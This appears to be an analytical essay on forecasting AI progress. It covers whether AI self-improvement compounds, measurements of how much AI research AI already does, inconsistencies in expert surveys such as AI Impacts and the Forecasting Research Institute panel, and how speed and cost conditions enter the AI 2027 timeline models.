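If the company replaced its 1,000 researchers with 1,000 copies of the fast and cheap system, the $100 million a year it spends on wages would pay for work done 30 times faster. With no extra computing power for experiments, research as a whole would go about 6.5 times faster (30^0.55). The exponents are rough estimates, and the formula may not hold for such a large change. But the formula gives the same answer for the narrow research system, which is just as fast and cheap.

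*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines AI as able to automate research only if it can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers "at an equal cost". The matched system would meet this standard, but the costly system would not.

Cost matters less if the AI is much better than any human researcher. A machine with insights that no human could have might advance the field more than thousands of ordinary researchers, even if it cost $10 billion a year. High costs therefore weaken Good's own argument less than the version about AGI. His machine would still have to finish its designs in a reasonable time, but he seems to have expected it to be fast. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, includes his estimate that computers would probably have a millionfold advantage over the brain in pulse speed.

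### Whether the gains compound

Chalmers quotes an argument about compounding that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work. Once human-level AI does the work, the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

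After four years, the speed would in theory be infinite. The laws of physics rule that out, and Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the argument, but it shows how much the timing depends on the AI's starting speed. If the first AI worked at a hundredth of human speed, like the slow system, the first doubling would take 200 years and the whole series 400. At 30 times human speed, the series would take seven weeks. Neither figure is realistic, because human engineers would achieve the first doubling long before the slow system did, and no AI could build chip factories fast enough to keep to the seven-week schedule.

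Chalmers points out that an intelligence explosion does not logically require a speed explosion, because each machine could be more intelligent than the last without being faster. His version of Good's argument goes from human-level AI to AI that surpasses every human, and then to AI that is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He allows decades for each step, so his conclusion could hold even if the first machines were expensive, but a forecaster who has to name a year needs to account for their cost.

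Chalmers also excludes cases in which something prevents a machine from using its abilities. He thinks a lack of resources could count as such an obstacle, or could mean that the machine never had the ability. He says the choice between these interpretations makes little difference to his argument. However, the choice determines whether the costly system, which nobody can afford to run in quantity, counts as "capable" of starting an intelligence explosion.

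Even a fast and cheap AI might not start an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow, because new ideas may become harder to find. They consider how much a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms speeds up the discovery of further improvements, with no growth in staff or computing power. If discovery speeds up by more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself. If it speeds up by exactly 1%, progress continues at a steady percentage each year, and if it speeds up by less, progress gradually slows.

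In industries from farming to semiconductors, the increase is well below 1%. AI differs because better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which can help find the next improvement. This extra feedback has to bring the total above 1%. The costly system would contribute almost nothing to this feedback.

The acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so some parts of AI development could improve quickly while others limit overall progress.

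### Self-improvement without general AI

The narrow research system could start the process even though it fails every test of breadth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" abilities, which affect the economy. They think narrow abilities, the only ones the feedback requires, are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term.

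General AI might not follow quickly. If a good AI lawyer required data that better algorithms couldn't replace, algorithms might become ten times as efficient while the AI's legal work hardly improved. But the narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples, which could make general AI much easier to build.

Breadth can still strengthen the feedback by bringing in money. An affordable AI that could do most jobs would earn revenue throughout the economy, which its owner could spend on chips and data for the next model. The narrow research system would have far fewer customers.

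### What AI researchers expected

In October 2023, the AI Impacts survey asked AI researchers what would happen after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the median answers:

| Outcome | Chance within 2 years of HLMI | Chance within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 20% | 80% |
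| AI vastly better than humans in all professions | 10% | 60% |

The definition of HLMI already includes breadth and low cost, yet the median respondent thought a dramatic acceleration within two years was unlikely. Researchers who considered rapid self-improvement part of what HLMI means would have answered close to 100%.

But the low two-year figures don't necessarily mean that respondents doubted the feedback. HLMI only has to be feasible, so companies might have barely begun to use it after two years. Another question avoided this problem by presenting an argument about a world in which AI systems do nearly all research and development. According to this argument, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" (41–60%) of being broadly correct.

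These answers barely changed between 2016 and 2023. The median chance of vastly superhuman AI within 30 years rose from 50% to 60%, and the other medians stayed the same. Most of the direct evidence about AI doing AI research is more recent.

### How much AI research AI does now

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its Claude models do. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports the results for August:

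- Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. This means that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.
- Claude did large parts of the task, or led it, in more than 90% of the work.
- None of the work reached AL5.

To reach AL5, an AI would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without help, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains.

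A serious weakness of the index is that Claude graded its own contribution. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from Slack messages and other internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

The index also measures how much of the work Claude does, not how fast the work gets done. If Claude completed its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times faster (1 / 0.74). Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report described the company's research as significantly faster with AI than without it, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

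Individual researchers may have gained more than that. Kwa starts with Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that they now produce about 2.8 times as much research (8^0.5). Kwa prefers an estimate of about 2.5, because AI may write wordier or less useful code. Under Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 2.5 times as productive makes AI research about 1.7 times as fast overall. To double the overall pace, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive.

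Other parts of the work have also failed to keep up with coding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's staff can't review code as fast as Claude produces it.

Kwa stresses that his estimate is a personal opinion, and the available surveys don't resolve the question. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found its staff survey weak evidence, partly because of the sample size and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

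OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed the system and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. OpenAI's claim is about what the system can do, so it doesn't establish how much faster the company's research has become.

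### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether these gains are large enough to compound. They measured AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On past trends, making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. They also estimated that algorithms improve roughly in proportion to research effort. For the process to sustain itself, a 6.5-point gain must therefore make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

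They then compared this threshold with Anthropic's recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said AI had made them about four times as productive. Even if that were true, productivity would have risen by only about 9% per point. At 15% per point, it would have risen more than ninefold.

The true gain was probably below 9%, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because staff productivity is only one part of research. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point has been worth more as AI has improved. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is also very rough and leaves out the money that better AI brings in. It suggests that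 AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration by mid-2026, but it is weak evidence about the next few years.

### Definition or prediction

Self-improvement is a prediction about strong AI, not part of its definition. The costly system would not speed up AI research even though it is general, and the narrow research system would.

One reason to include self-improvement in the definition is that an AI that could rapidly improve itself would matter far more than one that couldn't. But "strong AI will improve itself" would then be true by definition, and people would need another term to discuss whether a machine that can do all human work would improve itself. Anthropic treats this question as open. According to The Decoder, it describes full self-improvement as one of three possible futures, along with a stall in progress and continued gains under human direction.

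Changing the definition of intelligence wouldn't settle the question either. Muehlhauser (2012) suggests that a better definition might penalise resource use. The costly system would then count as less intelligent than a cheap system with the same abilities, but the cheap system's improvements might still not compound.

Forecasters should therefore predict the arrival of general AI separately from the point when AI greatly speeds up AI research. Those who expect the first general AI to be very expensive should predict that it will arrive some years before the speedup, while those who expect AI to master research before other kinds of work should predict that the speedup will come first.

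## Expert surveys: how question wording changes the dates

General AI and a large speedup of AI research could come in either order, because neither requires the other. Other milestones have a fixed order. For example, AI that is human-level at human cost also counts as human-level when cost is ignored, so a forecaster can't consistently expect the affordable version to come first.

More generally, if milestone A implies milestone B, then for every year t:

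P(A by year t) ≤ P(B by year t)

Here P is the probability that one forecaster gives to each milestone. A therefore cannot reach a 50% chance in an earlier year than B. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that something like the matched system (A) will be possible by 2040. Such a system would also meet the milestone of human-level AI at any cost (B), so she must give B at least a 50% chance by 2040. She may give it more, since an expensive system might come first.

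The rule also holds for averages. If everyone in a group thinks A is no more likely than B, the group's average probability for A can't be higher than its average for B. So a survey can test the rule even if different people answer the two questions, as long as the organisers assign the questions at random and enough people reply. The rule doesn't apply to two separate groups of experts, who may disagree, or to two questions that ask people to make different assumptions.

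### Two milestones in the wrong order

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. They asked about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people.

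Different people answered the two questions, according to the results summary quoted in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The HLMI question received 1,714 answers and the FAOL question 774. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

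AI Impacts collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It analysed 1,580 responses. According to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake.

| Year of survey | Responses | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
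|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In every round, researchers put FAOL more than half a century after HLMI. This order is odd because HLMI seems to imply FAOL. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. By the consistency rule, FAOL should then come no later than HLMI.

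Price can't explain the gap, because both definitions require machines to be cheaper than people. Both also concern feasibility, not adoption. If anything, the FAOL definition is slightly easier to meet, because it only requires that such machines "could be built".

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether researchers expected AI to do everything better than people and then sit unused for generations. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is much smaller at low probabilities. In 2023, the average forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

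### Possible explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording of a question changes people's answers. In the preprint and the published paper, they suggest several more specific reasons.

One possible explanation for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who answered the FAOL question could allow for a world war or a collapse of research. But such a disruption would have to be both likely and lasting to explain the whole gap. Suppose researchers would give FAOL a 90% chance by 2116 if science continued undisturbed. To lower that to 50%, they would have to believe there was a 44% chance of a disruption that prevented FAOL until at least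 then (0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5).

Another possible reason is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for FAOL, people predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for it. This may have reminded them that full automation includes the hardest job. Someone asked about "every task" without those earlier questions may picture a typical task instead.

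The forecast for a typical job can be very different from the forecast for every job. Suppose each of ten occupations has a 50% chance of being automatable by 2047. If the ten were unrelated, the chance that all would be automatable by then would be about 0.1% (0.5^10). If they all depended on the same breakthrough, it would be 50%. Real occupations lie somewhere in between. If this difference is why the FAOL dates are later, they may be more carefully considered, and the HLMI dates may be too early for what the definition requires.

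Respondents may also have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. The jobs they named as among the last to be automated are some evidence against this. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, and then management and the arts. Building trades and other manual work were not in the top five, although some healthcare jobs, such as surgery, are partly physical. AI researchers may simply have found it hardest to imagine a machine doing work like their own.

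Finally, respondents may have ignored the instruction to consider only feasibility. "Full automation of labour" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, and that could take much longer than building the machines. If this is the main reason, the FAOL date is partly a forecast of how employers and governments will behave. The results don't show what respondents had in mind, so they can't distinguish this explanation from the others.

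The 2023 survey also contains a smaller inconsistency. Researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, and the same chance of HLMI within 24 years. HLMI covers every task, so it should not come before AI can do one of the tasks that mathematicians do. The three-year gap could easily be due to chance, since only about 250 people answered each single-task question. But it fits the idea that people consider "every task" less carefully than they consider a hard example.

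### Which date becomes the headline

Articles about these surveys usually quote only the HLMI date. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) acknowledges that this biases the result, because it leaves out the much later answers about the similar FAOL milestone.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* considers tasks and occupations together and finds that researchers gave a 20% chance that automating all of them would be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. The HLMI result alone suggests that researchers gave human-level AI even odds by 2047, while the combined result suggests they thought it unlikely by then. The article recommends quoting two such points instead of a single median year, which hides how uncertain the experts are.

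The forecast date also depends on how the answers are summarised. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) was 100 years, or 2116. Averaging the respondents' probability curves from the same round gives 2136.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from a comparison that kept the definition the same. AI Impacts randomly split the people in its 2023 survey into two halves. It asked one half how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It gave the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and asked for the chance of reaching the milestone by each.

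The first half of respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while the second half put the same chance at 2057. Both halves read the same definition, with the same range of tasks and the same price condition. AI Impacts assigned people to the halves at random, so the difference almost certainly comes from the form of the question rather than from who answered it.

Asking about fixed dates also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so their published date of 2047 gives equal weight to two quite different answers.

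This 17-year difference is larger than the effect of most changes to a definition of AGI. By comparison, if prices fall fivefold a year, even the costly system would match human cost in about seven years. A forecaster who compared a survey answered in years with one answered in probabilities could easily mistake the effect of the question's form for that of a price condition.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

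The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked when AGI would exist. Under its definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional at no more than five times the professional's cost.

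The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. The Institute then asked respondents to assume it would and give a date. The median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Because of that assumption, 2050 isn't the year in which the experts think AGI is as likely as not to exist. Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives a rough overall figure for the experts:

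| Year | Chance of AGI, assuming it comes before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). If the conditional chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057. This date is approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

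The panel's answers do follow the consistency rule in one case. The Institute also asked when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. A system that outperformed 90% of software engineers at nearly all their work should be able to do this, so this milestone should come no later than AGI. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, about 20 years before their dates for AGI.

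The panel may be too cautious about the near future. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This early progress is a reason to doubt that the panel's later dates are well calibrated, though it doesn't prove that AGI will come before 2050.

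The AGI result is harder to interpret because a footnote in the Institute's article describes the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks. This requires greater ability than the 90th percentile and sets no price limit. The main text gives the fuller definition and is probably the better guide to what panellists considered.

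### Predicting AI or predicting the panel

The Institute asked when more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI exists, rather than asking directly when AGI would exist. This gives it a way to score the forecasts later, but it makes the answers depend on respondents' views of the panel as well as their views of AI.

titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised an earlier question of this kind. In 2025, the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. It asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the best match. The average expert's answer was 23%, and the Institute's report originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

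titotal pointed out that there are three different questions here: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid", and what share of the panel will choose it. Suppose someone thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. She should then give a 36% chance that the panel will choose "rapid":

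(0.23 × 0.9) + (0.77 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36

The share of panellists who will choose "rapid" is a different quantity again. If a forecaster expects most of them to choose it in one possible future and only a few in the other, her best estimate may fall between the two, at a share she doesn't expect in either future. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to answering the wrong question, and titotal suspected that many others had too.

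The Institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended asking about the panel. He argued that a direct question would be hard to score because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid. He also argued that asking about the panel separates a person's own stubborn opinions from what informed people as a group will conclude, and that this single question had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that forecasts should be scoreable where possible, but recommended also asking people directly for their own view.

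The 2026 question about AGI avoids part of this problem because experts answer with a probability and not a share of the panel. But the answer still combines an expert's beliefs about whether AGI will exist by a given date and whether the panel will have acknowledged it. Suppose an expert gives AGI a 60% chance of existing by 2050. If he thinks that most panellists won't declare AGI before it exists, and that there is an 80% chance they will acknowledge it by 2050 if it exists by then, he should answer 48%. His median date for the panel's agreement would be later than 2050, although his median date for AGI itself would be earlier. The size of the effect is unknown, but a panel could take years to agree that a system meets a standard covering every mainly non-physical occupation.

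The answer options can also influence respondents. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake in the 2025 report, argued in a reply to titotal that even the slow scenario was very optimistic. That scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Respondents who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no matching option, and reading three ambitious scenarios may have made such progress seem normal.

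### A stricter definition with an earlier date

The AI Impacts and Forecasting Research Institute results are a good example of how misleading it can be to compare definitions by comparing surveys.

| | HLMI | The Institute's AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Every task, including physical ones | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation |
| Quality | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional |
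| Running cost | Lower than a human's | Up to five times a human's |
| Status | Feasible | On sale, with most of the panel agreeing that it is AGI |
| 50% date | 2042 (asked in 2024) | 2050, if before 2100 (asked in 2026) |

HLMI's date is eight years earlier than the Institute milestone's, or about fifteen years earlier if one uses the rough overall figure of 2057 for that milestone. This is despite HLMI having stricter conditions on both range and price, which alone would suggest a later date.

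This doesn't break the consistency rule, because different people made the two forecasts. The Institute's definition is also stricter in other ways, since it specifies a high-performing professional and requires that the system be on sale and that the panel recognise it. HLMI would imply the Institute's AGI only if "better than human workers" meant better than almost all of them, companies sold the system, and the panel promptly recognised it.

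But the extra conditions may not explain the whole difference. The two groups have different expertise, and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed often answered in a form that produces early dates. The timing makes the difference more surprising, since AI Impacts' HLMI date moved 18 years closer between 2022 and 2024 and the Institute asked its question more than a year later.

Experts can also disagree widely when they answer the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the Institute's 2025 question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. One quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave only 30%, a gap that no difference in definition can explain. The review also warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The 2024 AI Impacts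 survey may have the opposite problem. Portfolio reports that it probably included too few people from leading AI companies. These companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds participants, and their leaders have tended to predict earlier dates than outside experts.

A small poll from October 2026 used a looser definition and produced much earlier dates. The news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. It asked them about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. As described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, the definition has no limit on speed or price. About 22% said such a system already existed, 24% expected one within two years, and 19% expected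 one in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years.

The poll dropped the price condition and asked about "a wide range" of tasks, and its date for AGI was more than a decade earlier than that of the latest AI Impacts survey. The definition probably explains some of the gap, since nobody could reasonably say that machines already do every task better and more cheaply than people. But the poll was also small, reached different people, and took place almost two years later. It changed the range of tasks, the standard of performance and the price condition together, so we can't tell how much any one of them matters.

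### An experiment on price alone

To measure how a price limit affects forecasts, researchers would need to vary only that limit. They could randomly divide experts into three groups and give them all the same description of AGI, with the same tasks and standard of performance. The first group's version would have no price limit, the second would allow up to five times the cost of a human doing the same work, and the third would allow no more than the human's cost. A fourth group's version could set a minimum speed instead. Every group would need to answer in the same form, because asking some for years and others for probabilities could hide the effect of the limits.

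The main difficulty is the number of people required. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

People needed in each group ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary, and δ (delta) is the average difference the researchers hope to detect. A survey with this many people has about an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Suppose experts' dates for AGI have a standard deviation of 30 years.

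| Difference between the groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 17 years (the effect of asking for a year or a probability) | About 50 |
| 7 years (no price limit, if the first system resembles the costly system) | About 290 |
| 3 years (no price limit, if the first system costs 100 times as much as a human) | 1,600 |
| 1 year (five times human cost instead of human cost) | 14,400 |

The differences in the last three rows assume that prices fall fivefold a year, though experts might expect a faster or slower fall. If that rate is roughly right, a survey the size of AI Impacts' could detect the effect of removing the price limit only if the first general AI were very expensive. It could not detect the effect of switching from AI Impacts' price limit to the Forecasting Research Institute's.

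Asking each expert for both dates would require far fewer people. The researchers could measure the gap between each person's two answers, so it would not matter if one expert expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2090. They could also check that nobody gave an earlier date for the affordable version. But people who see two prices side by side may assume their answers should differ. To test for this, the researchers could show half of the experts the cheaper version first and the other half the more expensive one, then compare the answers they gave before seeing the second price.

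## Timeline models: speed and cost as numbers in a forecast

A forecasting model can have separate numbers for ability, speed and price, while a survey answer combines an expert's views on all three in one date. The separate numbers let a reader see how many months a price condition adds to the forecast.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built such a model in *Timelines Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, produced the scenario. The model's target is much narrower than AGI, but its conditions on speed and cost are unusually exact.

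### The superhuman coder

The target is a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task in AI research as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company. It doesn't have to decide which research is worth doing. It must also meet two conditions:

- Each copy finishes tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.
- The company can run 30 copies for every engineer it employs, using 5% of its computing budget.

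Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers who each cost $100,000 a year. Running 30,000 copies of the fast and cheap system would cost $3 billion a year, and together the copies would do 900 times as much work as the engineers. The company would need a computing budget of $60 billion to meet the second condition. With a budget of $20 billion, the system would have to cost a third as much. The condition therefore gets easier to meet as AI companies' computing budgets grow, even if the AI stays the same. In the forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic simplify the two conditions to 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper than the best human researchers.

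### From a time horizon to a date

The simpler of their two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. It has six steps:

1. Start with 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.
2. Estimate the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's middle estimate was 10 years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months. Lifland's is so long partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.
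3. Estimate how quickly the time horizon grows. Their middle estimate was a doubling every 4.5 months. They thought it about as likely that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before as that the pace would stay constant.
4. Add time for the system to become 30 times faster and cheaper. The middle estimate is 4 months, with an 80% range of 0.5 to 30 months.
5. Shorten the total, because AI will speed up AI research along the way.
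6. Subtract about a month, because companies have better models internally than the ones they have released.

Lifland and Jurkovic ran the calculation thousands of times with different values, and both got a median of 2027. The table uses only their middle estimates and stops after step 4.

| | Months until the AI is able enough | Months including speed and cost | Share due to speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
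| Jurkovic, constant doubling time | 45 | 49 | 8% |
| Jurkovic, shrinking doubling time | 29 | 33 | 12% |
| Lifland, constant doubling time | 73 | 77 | 5% |
| Lifland, shrinking doubling time | 37 | 41 | 10% |

The delay would be even shorter in calendar time because it comes last, when AI is already speeding up research. Jurkovic expected that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 5.5 times as fast. In the model, half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, so overall progress would be 3.25 times as fast ((5.5 + 1) / 2). At close to that pace, four months of progress would take little more than one month.

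### Where the four months came from

Lifland and Jurkovic began by estimating, by eye from a METR chart, that AI did the median task in METR's tests for about a thirtieth of what a person would cost, and was perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper on average. AI was also about 5 times faster. They assumed that a system capable enough to be a superhuman coder would have similar advantages in cost and speed.

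To estimate the remaining delay, Lifland first considered a system that matched people in cost and speed, and so had no head start. Epoch AI had found that the price per token for a given performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50-fold. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, the cost of a given score had fallen about tenfold in four months, but Lifland gave this less weight because it reflected one unusually large improvement. He settled on a range of tenfold to 10,000-fold a year. At those rates, a thirtyfold fall takes about 4 to 18 months.

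Lifland then widened the range, because a cheaper system isn't always a faster one. In Epoch AI's data, a 300-fold fall in cost came with only about a 3.5-fold gain in speed. His final range was 1 to 48 months, and the model's middle estimate of 6.9 months is the geometric mean of those two figures (√(1 × 48)). Cutting that estimate by roughly half to allow for the head start gave the four months.

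The four-month estimate is therefore the middle of a very wide range, and later evidence suggests it was too short. A system that starts 5 to 10 times cheaper than a person must become another 3 to 6 times cheaper. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, as Gundlach and colleagues later found, that takes about 6 to 13 months.

The head start is also uncertain. Ord later found that the cost of AI work rises steeply near the limit of what a model can do. Jurkovic's best guess was that the first systems with the necessary ability would need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper before they cost less per hour than an engineer. But Jurkovic also thought they might be cheap from the start, since developers may never let running costs rise far above human pay.

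The four-month adjustment is roughly the wait, within coding, between AI that matches human speed and cost and AI that is fast and cheap. It doesn't measure the gap between human-level AI at any cost and AI at human cost, because the model's time-horizon estimate already requires AI to work at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. The model gives no date for human-level AI at any cost, and subtracting four months doesn't produce one.

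Lifland and Jurkovic's other method gives speed and cost more weight. It starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, then adds the time needed to overcome each remaining obstacle, such as large codebases and vague instructions. It measures each obstacle in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Forecaster | Speed and cost | All obstacles | Share due to speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6.9 months | 42.5 months | 16% |
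| Jurkovic | 6 months | 32.6 months | 18% |
| FutureSearch, a forecasting company | 13.5 months | 74.6 months | 18% |

These totals are sums of middle estimates, so they are approximate. They also leave out the time needed to reach the RE-Bench level.

### titotal's criticism

titotal, who also criticised the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, examined the model's code and argued that it had little support from evidence. The main objection was to the version in which each doubling takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together can never bring the total above 45 months (4.5 / 0.1). The time horizon then becomes infinite, even if it starts at a nanosecond and the target is a trillion years.

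On Lifland's middle estimates, adding four months for speed and cost delays the superhuman coder as much as raising the required time horizon from 10 years to almost 900 years. The adjustment looks important here only because, on this curve, even huge differences in required ability barely change the forecast date.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data that matched the past about equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a time horizon of a few months. As for the separate obstacles in the other method, including speed and cost, titotal objected that they were guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody could check them.

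Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, acknowledged several mistakes and awarded titotal $500 for finding them. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. But they argued that a model can't include every important factor and have good data on each, and that theirs was still the least bad model available.

Their reply is reasonable for speed and cost, because leaving out the adjustment would mean guessing that it is zero, which is less plausible than four months. The reply supports the overall date less well, because that date depends mostly on the curve and on how much AI speeds up research. In May 2025, Lifland changed how the model handles diminishing returns to research, and this alone delayed the median by 13 months, more than three times the speed and cost adjustment.

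### The automated coder

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the original model and changed its main milestone to the "automated coder". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The new milestone doesn't specify a multiple of human speed or cost, but it does limit computing power. According to a footnote in the December article, automated coders working alone must get as much done as the human coders would without AI, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power.

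Suppose again that the company has 1,000 engineers who each cost $100,000 a year.

- The costly system fails, because 1,000 copies would cost $10 trillion a year.
- The slow system could do the same total amount of work for $100 million a year with 100,000 copies, but it would fail if much of the coding had to happen in sequence.
- The matched system passes if the company's computing budget is at least $2 billion, since 1,000 copies would cost $100 million.
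- The fast and cheap system passes easily, and so does the narrow research system, because coding is part of AI research.

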